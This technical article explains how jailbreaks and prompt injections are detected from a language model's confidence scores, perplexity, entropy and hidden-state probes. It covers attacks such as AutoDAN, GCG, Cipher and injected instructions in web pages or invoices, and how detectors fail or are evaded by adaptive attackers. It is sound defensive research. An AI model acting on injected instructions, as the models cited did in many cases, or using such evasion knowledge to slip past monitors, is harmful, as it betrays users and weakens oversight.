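# Rejecting manipulated prompts by a language model's internal confidence, and how this fails

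## What the detector reads and what it should catch

Some defences for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, use the model's internal signals to detect manipulated prompts. A manipulated prompt is an input that someone has altered to make the model do something its developer or user did not want. An internal detector computes a score from numbers the model produces while turning the prompt into a reply, whereas many other filters examine the text of the prompt or reply. If the score suggests manipulation, the system refuses the prompt or sends it for a closer check.

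Manipulation takes two main forms. A jailbreak is a prompt written or optimised to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in a document, email or web page that a model processes while working for someone other than the attacker. Injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The US standards agency NIST (2025) compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

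### One prompt through the model

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is a borderline harmless prompt, meaning an innocent request that resembles a harmful one. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are perhaps eight here, including the question mark. The software also adds a few marker tokens to show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins.

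The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, and a second step transforms each list on its own. The output for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so an eight-token prompt produces about a million numbers before the model generates any text.

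Different layers of a model encode different information. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) describes a shift from local syntax in early layers to meaning and task in deeper ones. The experiments in *NeuroBreak* (2025) are consistent with this. They used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, to recognise harmful prompts at each layer. Accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. But deeper layers are not always better. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best layer for detecting signs of injected text was layer 2 of 32 in one model and layer 38 of 78 in another.

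After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state *h* by a large matrix *W* with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The results, *z = Wh*, are the logits: one raw score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, give an example with a three-token vocabulary, where logits of 10, 9 and 1 become probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001. If the model is choosing the first token of its reply, the largest probability, 0.731, is the first-token confidence. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the probability is spread. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 0.58 in this example. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the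 process. Each run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

### Where to take the reading

Detectors commonly read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can draw on the whole prompt. Its hidden state also determines the next word, which is the reason *PIShield* (2025) gives for reading there. Dong and colleagues likewise found that signs of an injection were clearest near the marker that opens the assistant's turn and weakened once the agent had written out its next action.

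What a detector measures can change if it reads the model's hidden states a few tokens later. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt, after the closing markers. The hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model would refuse at the second. In a successful jailbreak, the request is harmful but the model doesn't refuse, so a detector that reads the second position may register little more than the absence of a refusal.

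A related problem in late layers is that a probe can detect the model's next word instead of its knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) documents this in Qwen3-1.7B, where a late-layer probe separated refusals from wrong answers. The model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when the probe was projected onto the vocabulary, its ten top tokens were all variants of "as". Those refusals concerned missing knowledge rather than danger, but a late-layer safety probe could go wrong in the same way.

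A detector can instead score every token of the prompt, which suits long inputs. One bad sentence in a fifty-page document barely changes the average score, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) bases the decision on the highest-scoring tokens. However, each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

Reading the first token of the reply requires only output probabilities, not hidden states. This worked on some chat models from 2023, but the first token is less informative in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that one such model, given harmful requests, put a probability of 0.55 on "Okay" and 0.45 on "Alright" as its opening word. It tended to open this way even when it went on to refuse.

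The last option is to keep reading while the model writes, as *TrajGuard* (2026) does. This can reveal an intention that the prompt concealed, but only after the reply has begun. In reasoning models, the timing of the reading matters a good deal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score through the reasoning of models with poor safety results. The score stayed high, then collapsed in the last few tokens before the answer. Yang and colleagues, using a different measure, saw the collapse at the first generated token. Until someone reconciles these findings, a refusal score taken at a single point in a reasoning model is suspect.

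### Three meanings of internal confidence

Internal confidence can mean any number computed from a model's probabilities or hidden states and used to accept or reject a prompt. Papers use the term for at least three quantities, and one can be high while another is low for the same prompt.

One signal a detector can read is how confident the model is in its next word. The detector treats low confidence as suspicious, on the theory that a jailbreak pulls the model between answering and refusing. This fails when an attack settles the conflict in favour of answering. Chen and colleagues tested AutoDAN, an automatic method for producing readable jailbreaks, on the older open model Vicuna-13B. They compared pairs of one jailbreak and one harmless prompt. In about 95 of 100 pairs, the model began its reply to the jailbreak more confidently, so a rule that flagged low confidence would have rated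 the harmless prompt as more suspicious.

A detector can also measure typicality, which is how close a prompt's hidden states lie to those of known harmless prompts. A harmless question in a rare language may lie far from every reference prompt even though the model gives nearly all its probability to one next word. Typicality can also vary by layer. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), jailbreaks were closer to malicious prompts in shallow layers and closer to harmless ones in deeper layers, so a detector that checked typicality only in deep layers would tend to let them through.

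The remaining quantity is the probability of malice that a trained probe outputs. Here a high value is suspicious, and it reflects whatever separated malicious from benign examples in training. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes in the standard way on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They then tested them on the same moments of those tasks with the injection removed. The probes flagged a median of 80% of this ordinary agent traffic across six models. The training data had contained no attack-free runs, so the probes had partly learned when in a conversation attacks arrive.

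### Harm, jailbreak and injection

Studies often group plainly worded harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections under labels such as "malicious" or "unsafe". A plain request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but not manipulated, and a well-trained model will usually refuse it without a detector. The dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) separates the two properties by including all four combinations of plain or adversarial form and harmful or harmless content. Harmless requests in jailbreak style, such as a request for a bread recipe inside an elaborate role-play, help show which property a detector responds to, because a detector of harm should pass them while a detector of jailbreak style will flag them.

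Many test sets lack such a group. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) study how entropy changes along a prompt and present these changes as a signal of jailbreaks. Their positive examples come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist largely of harmful requests in plain words. The signal separated positive examples from harmless prompts less well when the harmless prompts were written in a similar style, which suggests that it depends on style at least as much as on harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), the instruction for sorting malicious from benign prompts mentions only harmful, unethical or illegal content. The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues are meant to detect cyber misuse, whether or not the user has disguised it. Detecting cyber misuse is a sensible goal for a developer, but good results at it are not evidence about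 manipulation in general.

Injection has even less to do with harmful content. "Send the March invoice to this address" is an ordinary sentence, and it becomes an attack only when it sits in a web page that the user asked to have summarized. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that calls on the agent to do something other than what the user requested. A note asking human readers to bring a laptop to a meeting is an instruction but not an injection. Because the definition depends on the user's task as well as on the text, there is no particular reason to expect a harm detector to catch an injection. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) asks its detectors separately whether the text tries to redirect the original task, whether it tries to get around safeguards, and whether it contains harmful content. Anyone judging a claimed detection result can check which of these questions the test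 data covers.

Several authors use "direct prompt injection" for malicious instructions in the user's own prompt and "indirect prompt injection" for those in outside material. Below, "prompt injection" without an adjective means the indirect kind.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores each of ten prompts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious prompts. The prompts and scores are invented.

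| Prompt | Manipulated? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play wrapped around a request for a weapon design | yes | 0.94 |
| Web page with a hidden order to forward the user's emails | yes | 0.81 |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | no | 0.71 |
| Harmful request written in a cipher | yes | 0.62 |
| A villain's speech for a school play | no | 0.44 |
| Invoice with a discreet instruction to change the payee | yes | 0.35 |
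| Email asking staff to hand in their old badges | no | 0.30 |
| Translation of a menu | no | 0.12 |
| Summary of a sales report | no | 0.08 |
| Recipe for rye bread | no | 0.05 |

The system flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four manipulated prompts, so the detection rate (also called the true-positive rate or recall) is 75%. It also flags one of the six harmless prompts, the Python question, so the false-positive rate is 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 catches all four manipulated prompts but doubles the false-positive rate to 33%. Raising it to 0.75 eliminates the false positives but misses half the manipulated prompts.

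AUROC summarises the ranking without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random manipulated prompt scores as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's four manipulated and six harmless prompts make 24 pairs, and the manipulated prompt scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Despite this fairly high AUROC, the detector blocks the programmer and lets the altered invoice through at a threshold of 0.5. The table is also unrealistic because four of its ten prompts are attacks. In real traffic, attacks are rare, so most alarms can be false.

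### Why anyone expects internals to help

A model's hidden states can often be used to tell that a request is harmful, even when the model answers it. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the hidden states at the end of the instruction, harmful requests the model had accepted were closer to harmful requests it had refused than to harmless ones. They built a detector on this finding and tested it on jailbreaks that use persuasion. With Qwen2, it classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful content.

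Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied the few hundred attacks, out of roughly 10,000 attempts, in which a model refused the original request but answered the disguised version. Refusal-related activity in the middle layers persisted in these cases, but it was 44% weaker in Llama-2-7B and 28% weaker in Llama-3-8B than for the undisguised requests. A detector that read internal activity still did far better than the models' own refusals. On Gemma-2B it raised the average F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number, from 0.470 to 0.853. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, also found that refusal-related activity persists under attack, with probes up to 99% accurate before the model writes anything.

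For injections, Dong and colleagues describe a "knowledge–action gap". Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.975 on Qwen3-8B for kinds of attack, task and agent instruction absent from training, yet the same model carried out 47.2% of the attacks in their difficult settings. The gap is probably real, but the AUROC overstates how well the probes work. Kale and Vishwanath rebuilt this type of test and scored 0.91 to 0.98 with seven simple statistics, such as position in the conversation and text length, none of which used the model. When they compared each attack with its injection-free counterpart, standard probes fell to a median of 0.87 in familiar applications, which is still a usable signal. For jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal stayed strong in only some cases.

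Reading hidden states also adds little expense, because the model computes them anyway and the detector needs only a small calculation on top. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model read every prompt could double the bill. Whoever hosts the model can read its hidden states directly. A team that rents a closed model can run the same text through a small open model and read that model's hidden states instead. Dong and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B on conversations produced by other models, and its probe did about as well as the probes built for those models.

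After choosing a target and a reading point, the builder needs a score, which can come from the model's confidence in its next words, a trained probe, or comparison with known prompts and directions. The builder then sets a threshold, taking into account how many false alarms the service can tolerate. Next, the builder must test the detector on prompts unlike its training data, and then against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the detector and tries to get past it. The builder needs these results before deciding what the detector should do in service and which other checks should back it up.

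## Scoring a prompt by the model's confidence in its next words

The idea of rejecting an input because the model is unsure of its answer comes from image recognition. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that takes the highest probability a classifier gives to any label and distrusts the image if that probability is low. Misclassified images, and images unlike the training data, tended to score lower than images the classifier got right. But someone can alter an image so that the classifier gives it a wrong label with high confidence. In 2020 David Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers to spread their probability over all labels for such images, so that a confidence threshold would reject them. Most confidence scores for language models are used without similar training, so a manipulated prompt can pass if the model answers it confidently.

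### Free Jailbreak Detection

Chen and colleagues applied the low-confidence rule to chatbots in September 2025, in a method they call Free Jailbreak Detection. The detector first puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the user's prompt. The model processes the combined text as usual and produces a logit z(i) for every word that could open the reply. The detector divides these logits by a number T, the temperature, applies softmax and takes the largest probability:

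confidence = max over i of [ exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T) ]

If the confidence is below a threshold, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak. Otherwise the model finishes its reply, which the user receives. The temperature here affects only the score, unlike the temperature that chat software uses to make replies more or less varied.

The instruction is meant to raise the model's confidence on harmless prompts more than on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak takes up so much of the model's attention that the instruction has little effect. When they estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the first word of Vicuna-7B's replies, the instruction did contribute more when the prompt was harmless. The instruction need not be about safety. On Llama-2-7B, "Let's think step by step" raised the AUROC against AutoDAN from 0.887 to 0.961, almost exactly as much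 as an instruction to respond safely did.

### What temperature can change

Some models give their first word such a high probability that nearly every prompt gets a confidence close to 1. Suppose that only two words could open the reply, and that the more likely word's score is 12 points higher than the other's for one prompt and 8 points higher for another. A lead of g points gives a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)) at temperature T. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 changes the two confidences from 0.99999 and 0.99966 to 0.95 and 0.88, which widens the difference between them from about 0.0003 to about 0.07.

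The wider gap makes a threshold easier to place but doesn't change the ranking, because with only two candidate words, a bigger lead for the top word gives higher confidence at every temperature. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so any improvement in it must come from the other words in the distribution.

Chen and colleagues show how this can happen by comparing two sets of logits. Their example of 10, 9 and 1 gives a confidence of 0.731, while 10, 8 and 8 gives 0.787. At a temperature of 2 the order reverses, with 0.619 for the first set and 0.576 for the second, because a higher temperature raises the combined probability of two moderately unlikely words more than that of one likely word and one very unlikely word. The effect can be much larger in a full vocabulary. If 32,000 words, about as many as Llama 2 has, all had logits 20 below the top word's, they would share less than 0.01%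 of the probability at a temperature of 1 and 59% at 2.

The reversals do occur in practice, though the differences in confidence are tiny. For one pair of prompts, Llama-2-7B's confidence was 0.9999807 on the jailbreak and 0.9999777 on the harmless prompt. Raising the temperature to 1.25 reversed the order, with 0.99980 on the jailbreak and 0.99982 on the harmless prompt. A builder has to calculate such scores at full precision, since common 16-bit formats would round all four numbers to 1.

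According to Chen and colleagues, temperatures above 1 should help because jailbreaks make the unlikely words more similar in probability. Their tuning only partly supports this. When they searched temperatures from 0 to 2 on labelled examples, the best one was below 1 for two of the six models (0.35 for Vicuna-13B and 0.79 for Guanaco-13B). The temperature therefore needs tuning for each model, but this takes little data. On Llama-2-7B, a fifth of the training examples gave nearly the same temperature and results as the whole set.

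### How well it worked

The tests covered Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, three families of open chat models from 2023, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC for the smaller versions against AutoDAN and against Cipher, a jailbreak that disguises the request in code.

| Model and attack | Plain confidence | Temperature only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
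| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.786 | 0.796 |
| Guanaco-7B, AutoDAN | 0.659 | 0.708 | 0.845 | 0.895 |
| Llama-2-7B, Cipher | 0.921 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.990 |
| Vicuna-7B, Cipher | 0.640 | 0.797 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| Guanaco-7B, Cipher | 0.483 | 0.491 | 0.817 | 0.830 |

Most of the improvement came from the instruction, and temperature then added between 0.006 and 0.05. On Vicuna-7B, as on the 13B version, plain confidence tended to be higher for AutoDAN prompts than for ordinary ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. Treating high confidence as suspicious would correct this on Vicuna-7B, but it would make detection of Cipher prompts on the same model worse than chance.

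The instruction can also make detection worse. On Vicuna-13B, it lowered the AUROC against AdvPrompter, another generator of readable jailbreaks, from 0.902 to 0.722. Even so, the full method outperformed the other detectors in most tests. On Llama-2-7B against AutoDAN, three of those other detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.82: a likelihood filter, a method that compares replies to altered copies of the prompt, and one that examines the model's gradients.

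The error rates are less encouraging than the AUROC, and few services could refuse as many legitimate requests as the detector flagged. Against AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B, it caught 93% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna-7B it caught 68% and flagged 23%, and on Guanaco-13B it caught 87% and flagged 44%.

The harmless prompts were also fairly easy. They came from ordinary conversations, reasoning problems and tests of language understanding, and included no set of borderline cases. One of Chen and colleagues' hypotheses is that jailbreaks lower confidence because they are unlike the model's training data. If so, an odd but innocent prompt could lower it too. A request for a poem could also lower it, because a poem can reasonably begin with many different words.

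The method adds little computing time. A batch that normally took 394 seconds took 396, compared with 1,568 for the method that alters copies of the prompt. However, the model answers a slightly different prompt from the one the user wrote. With the instruction added, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of reply quality, rose from 9.4% to 19.6%, while its score on the harder Arena-Hard test fell from 0.5 to 0.4. An operator would need to recheck the quality of replies before switching the detector on.

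### Training on output probabilities

Chen and colleagues also trained the instruction itself, adjusting its numerical representation so that the model concentrated its probability on one opening word for harmless prompts and spread it evenly over the vocabulary for jailbreaks. Stutz and colleagues had earlier done much the same with image labels. Chen and colleagues trained on two attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, the second of which automatically adds optimised and usually unreadable text to a request. On Vicuna-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.796 to 0.997 against AutoDAN, and from 0.863 to 0.931 against Cipher, an attack they had not trained on.

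In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier on a larger part of the output distribution. They observed that the model usually has one or two likely first words after a harmless prompt but more after an attacked prompt, so the entropy is higher. Their detector takes the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions in the reply and converts them to negative logarithms. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then labels the prompt from these 250 numbers. The classifier learns from examples of each model's behaviour, so the method does not depend on jailbreaks always lowering confidence.

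This approach needs labelled attacks, and the examples used were all jailbreaks that had worked on the model being tested. The harmless test prompts covered a narrow range. In the Llama 2 test, 2,000 of the 2,400 came from QNLI, a dataset built from factual questions, which probably have more predictable openings than most requests to a chatbot.

### Likelihood filters

A likelihood filter scores the words of the prompt instead of the reply. The model gives each token of the prompt a probability based on the tokens before it, and the filter combines these into the perplexity:

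perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

The perplexity would be 4 if every token had a probability of one in four, and 1,000 if every token had a probability of one in a thousand. The filter flags prompts with high perplexity, on the theory that an attack contains strange text.

Perplexity usually distinguishes GCG attacks from ordinary prompts. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 against GCG on all six models. On Vicuna-7B it scored 0.986, compared with 0.725 for Free Jailbreak Detection.

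Fluent attacks pass the filter because perplexity doesn't measure what the words mean. Against one group of hand-written jailbreaks, it scored between 0.49 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. Against Cipher it scored below 0.03, because those prompts follow a fixed format with worked examples and are more predictable than ordinary conversation. On Llama 2, it also ranked prompts in the wrong order against PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to another. An injected sentence in plain English would be no easier for the filter to detect.

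A good AUROC does not guarantee a good filter, even against GCG. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, tested a perplexity filter on Llama-3-8B. It let through 62% of GCG prompts and every prompt from five other kinds of attack, including AutoDAN and harmful requests in other languages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a threshold calibrated on outside data. That may explain the GCG result, but no threshold would have worked for attacks where the AUROC is near 0.5.

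### Entropy along the prompt and across layers

Perplexity is an average, so it discards the order of the surprises. Nikolenko and colleagues tested whether that order matters. They multiplied every token's hidden state at eight layers of each model by the matrix *W*, which the model normally applies only after the last layer. This method, called the logit lens, gives a rough guess at the next word from partway through the network. They then calculated the entropy of each guess, giving a sequence of entropies along the prompt for each of the eight layers.

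One trend score is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of positions where the value rises minus the number where it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the entropies of four tokens are 5, 4, 4.5 and 2. Five of the six pairs fall and one rises, so τ is −0.67. Reversing the order changes τ to +0.67 but leaves the mean at 3.875. A simpler score, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in the expected direction.

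About two-thirds of the way through the network, the trends separated harmful from harmless prompts more consistently than the averages did. When Nikolenko and colleagues compared ordinary chat prompts with harmful requests from AdvBench, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.89 on Qwen3-8B and 0.62 on Gemma-7B, while Kendall's τ had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.83 on all three. Over six pairings of harmless and harmful datasets, the AUROC for monotonicity averaged 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma.

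Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that static averages carry little signal, but their appendix supports a narrower claim. At the final layer, mean entropy scored an average of 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen, close to the best trend scores, but it reached only 0.64 on Gemma. A team without access to the middle layers could use this version because it needs only output probabilities. The appendix figures may be slightly too high, since none is below 0.5 even where the main text reports a lower value for the same score.

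The cause of the trend is unclear. Entropy fell over the course of harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen but rose on Gemma, so a detector built for one model could be wrong in most cases on another. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, without the safety training that trains a chatbot to refuse, so a conflict between answering and refusing is unlikely to explain the trend.

The signal depends so strongly on writing style that the ranking can reverse. When Nikolenko and colleagues used borderline requests as the harmless set, monotonicity's average AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. The worst result was 0.09, on Llama with StrongREJECT as the harmful set. The researchers did not compare the trends with simple measures such as prompt length, so they cannot rule out that the trends mostly reflect how each dataset was written.

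### Asking the model a question about the prompt

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, a different group from the creators of Free Jailbreak Detection, named their score Internal Confidence. They designed it to predict whether a model can answer a question correctly, so that a system could look up information or call a larger model when needed. The prompt asks the model to say only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question accurately. The method then compares the logits of those two words:

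P(yes) = exp(z(yes)) / ( exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no)) )

This calculation uses the last token at the last layer. Internal Confidence repeats it at every layer for the last few tokens and takes a weighted average of the results. The weights shrink as exp(−αd²), where d is the distance from the last layer or the last token and α sets how quickly they shrink. The method requires no training, and the model does not have to write an answer.

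Averaging helped little or not at all on Phi-3-mini, the smallest of the three models tested. Internal Confidence separated trivia questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.649 for P(yes) at the last layer alone. On science questions, the figures were 0.607 and 0.613.

None of this supports using Internal Confidence to reject manipulated prompts. The tests used factual and mathematical questions, and the score measures whether the model knows the answer. A jailbreak asking how to make a dangerous chemical would probably score as answerable if the model knows the recipe, while a difficult but harmless maths problem would probably score as doubtful.

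The same technique is more useful with a different question. SelfGrader asks a model to grade the maliciousness of the user's request from 0 to 100, using a set of graded examples as a guide. The detector reads the logits of the number tokens and calculates the average grade they imply. It does the same for a second grade, of how benign the request is, then subtracts that grade from 100 and averages the result with the first. If the malicious grade is 80 and the benign grade is 30, the score is (80 + 70)/2 = 75. The default threshold is 50.

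On Llama-3-8B, an average of 2.5% of jailbreaks passed across six kinds of attack, and the false-positive rate was 1.9%. The highest pass rate was 11.8%, for harmful requests in other languages. In a separate test, 5.3% of prompt injections passed. The harmless prompts included a borderline set, so these results are stronger evidence than those for Free Jailbreak Detection.

Much of SelfGrader's performance depended on its prompt design. Without the graded examples, 70% of jailbreaks passed, and without the benign grade, the false-positive rate rose to 29%. QGuard, an earlier method that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, blocked every attack in the same comparison but also flagged nearly every harmless prompt. SelfGrader takes more computation than reading the first word of a reply, since the model has to process two grading prompts before it can answer. The check took 0.77 seconds, compared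 with 0.86 seconds for an unprotected reply.

### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for its probabilities, though a team might consider using it with the many closed models that return only text. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures in 30 models. On classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the correlation between this rating and the model's probability for its chosen answer averaged only 0.135.

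Part of the reason is that neither number varies much in models trained to follow instructions. Their probabilities often cluster near 1, and their stated scores cluster near the top of the scale. Approval or criticism in the prompt could raise the stated score without bringing it closer to the model's probabilities, which suggests that a manipulative prompt could do the same.

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's stated confidence and its answer independently. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered questions to lower the stated confidence of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, while trying to preserve the questions' meaning. When they swapped, replaced or removed words, average confidence fell by 7.6 percentage points. Confidence dropped on fewer than half of the questions, yet the models changed 42% of their originally correct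 answers. A detector that flagged only low stated confidence would have missed many of these changes.

The size of the drop also depended on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. On one set of reasoning questions, synonym substitutions lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 96.3% to 95.6% when it answered directly, but from 85.2% to 71.1% when it rated each step of its working. These attacks aimed to lower confidence, whereas someone trying to pass a filter that rejects low-confidence prompts would want to raise it. The results show that the model's confidence is unstable, but not how easily an attacker could raise it.

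### When these scores are worth trying

Output probabilities are a sensible starting point for a team that cannot read hidden states but can get the probabilities of the most likely words. With only this access to GPT-3.5, Free Jailbreak Detection reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 against jailbreaks developed on other models. The method also suits a team with too few known attacks to train a probe. A team with both hidden states and good labelled examples should compare any confidence score with a trained probe, which takes about as little compute to run.

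The most important early test is whether the score separates manipulated prompts from harmless ones in the expected direction on the model in question. The team should check this separately for each kind of attack, because an average over all attacks can hide one that fails, such as AutoDAN on Vicuna. The harmless prompts should include borderline requests and prompts whose replies could begin in many ways. First-word confidence is of little use for a reasoning model that starts almost every reply with "Okay" or "Alright".

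A perplexity filter is still useful as a narrow check for unreadable attack strings if the team sets the threshold using its own traffic. A grading prompt in the style of SelfGrader has the best results of the methods here, so it suits a service that can handle the extra processing. Free Jailbreak Detection should not be the only basis for refusing a prompt, because of its false-positive rates and because an attacker with full access reduced its AUROC to 0.48 on Vicuna-7B. It could still help select prompts for a check that takes more compute.

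## Scoring a prompt with a classifier trained on hidden states

A team with labelled attacks and access to a model's hidden states can train a classifier on those states, called a probe. The probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, including accidental differences such as topic or length, so its detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was in the training data.

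### Building a probe

The builder collects prompts and labels each one 1 if it is manipulated and 0 if it is harmless. The model processes every prompt once, with its weights unchanged, and the builder saves the hidden states from the chosen layers and tokens. Many builders then rescale each dimension of the hidden states so that all dimensions have the same average and spread across the training set.

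The simplest probe is logistic regression. It multiplies every number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability of manipulation:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The total z is the probe's score. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, +4 to 98% and −1 to 27%. A probe for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights and one constant.

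Training searches for the weights and constant that give the lowest average loss. For a prompt with label y, the usual loss is the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

If the probe gives a prompt a score of 2, p is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the prompt is manipulated and 2.13 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set almost perfectly by chance, so builders often add a penalty on large weights. Kale and Vishwanath do this in their prompt-injection probes. They also count each attack more heavily, because harmless examples outnumber attacks by about three to one.

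The builder can choose a layer by training one probe per layer and comparing the probes on held-out examples. When Kale and Vishwanath did this, most layers scored close to 1.0, so the scores barely distinguished them. They took the near-tied layer closest to the middle of the model, which was not the best choice for every model. Combining several layers avoids the need to choose one.

Averaging the hidden states over the whole prompt, instead of using only the last token's, can obscure the signal the classifier needs. On a benchmark of disguised sexual prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.33 with averaging, about 0.6 lower than with the last token.

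An added instruction may make the last-token reading more informative. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) examines a method that adds a short instruction after the user's text, reads the hidden state at the last token, and discards the instruction before the model replies. This adds little computation because the model can reuse what it has already computed for the prompt. Tillman and Mossing (2025) had earlier found that an instruction describing the detection task improved monitoring on unfamiliar prompts.

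### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for combining those scores into a single score. Kramár and colleagues compared several rules for their cyber-misuse probes. The attacks in their training set were short harmful requests and conversations that became harmful over several turns. The set contained no standard jailbreaks or very long prompts.

In these formulas, x(j) is the hidden state at token j of a prompt with n tokens. The simplest rule is the mean:

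mean = (1/n) Σ w · x(j)

A moving average gives recent tokens more influence. The probe updates a running value m after every token and uses the highest value that m reaches:

m(j) = α w · x(j) + (1 − α) m(j − 1), with m(0) = 0 and α = 0.5

More elaborate probes first pass each hidden state through a small neural network, whose output is y(j). An attention probe then learns a list of numbers v that scores each token and a list q that sets how much the score counts:

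attention = Σ exp(q · y(j)) (v · y(j)) / Σ exp(q · y(j))

Each pair of lists is a head, and the probe adds up the results of several heads. The maximum-per-head rule, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, drops the weights and uses only the highest-scoring token for each head:

MultiMax = Σ over heads of max over j of [ v · y(j) ]

The maximum of rolling means applies the attention formula to every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result:

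rolling = max over t of [ Σ a(j) (v · y(j)) / Σ a(j) ], where a(j) = exp(q · y(j)) and j runs from t − 9 to t

Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that each score +4, and the other 990 tokens each score −1. The mean is (40 − 990)/1,000 = −0.95, so a probe with a threshold of 0 lets the prompt pass. A ten-token rolling mean reaches +4 when its window covers the harmful passage, so the probe flags the prompt.

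The table also includes the same ten tokens in a prompt of a million tokens, and a harmless prompt with one stray token that scores +4. All the numbers are invented and assume a single head. In the attention row, a token that scores +4 has 150 times the weight of any other token. In the rolling row, all tokens have equal weight.

| Rule | 10 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 10 harmful tokens in 1,000,000 | 1 stray token in 1,000 |
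|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.95 | −1.00 | −0.995 |
| Moving average | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Attention | 2.01 | −0.99 | −0.35 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Rolling mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 |

Attention works on the shorter prompt, but in the longer one the ordinary tokens outweigh the ten harmful ones. The equal-weight rolling mean gets all three cases right. Kramár and colleagues' version is less protected against stray tokens because it weights the tokens within each window. With the same 150-fold weight, the stray token would give its window a score of 3.7.

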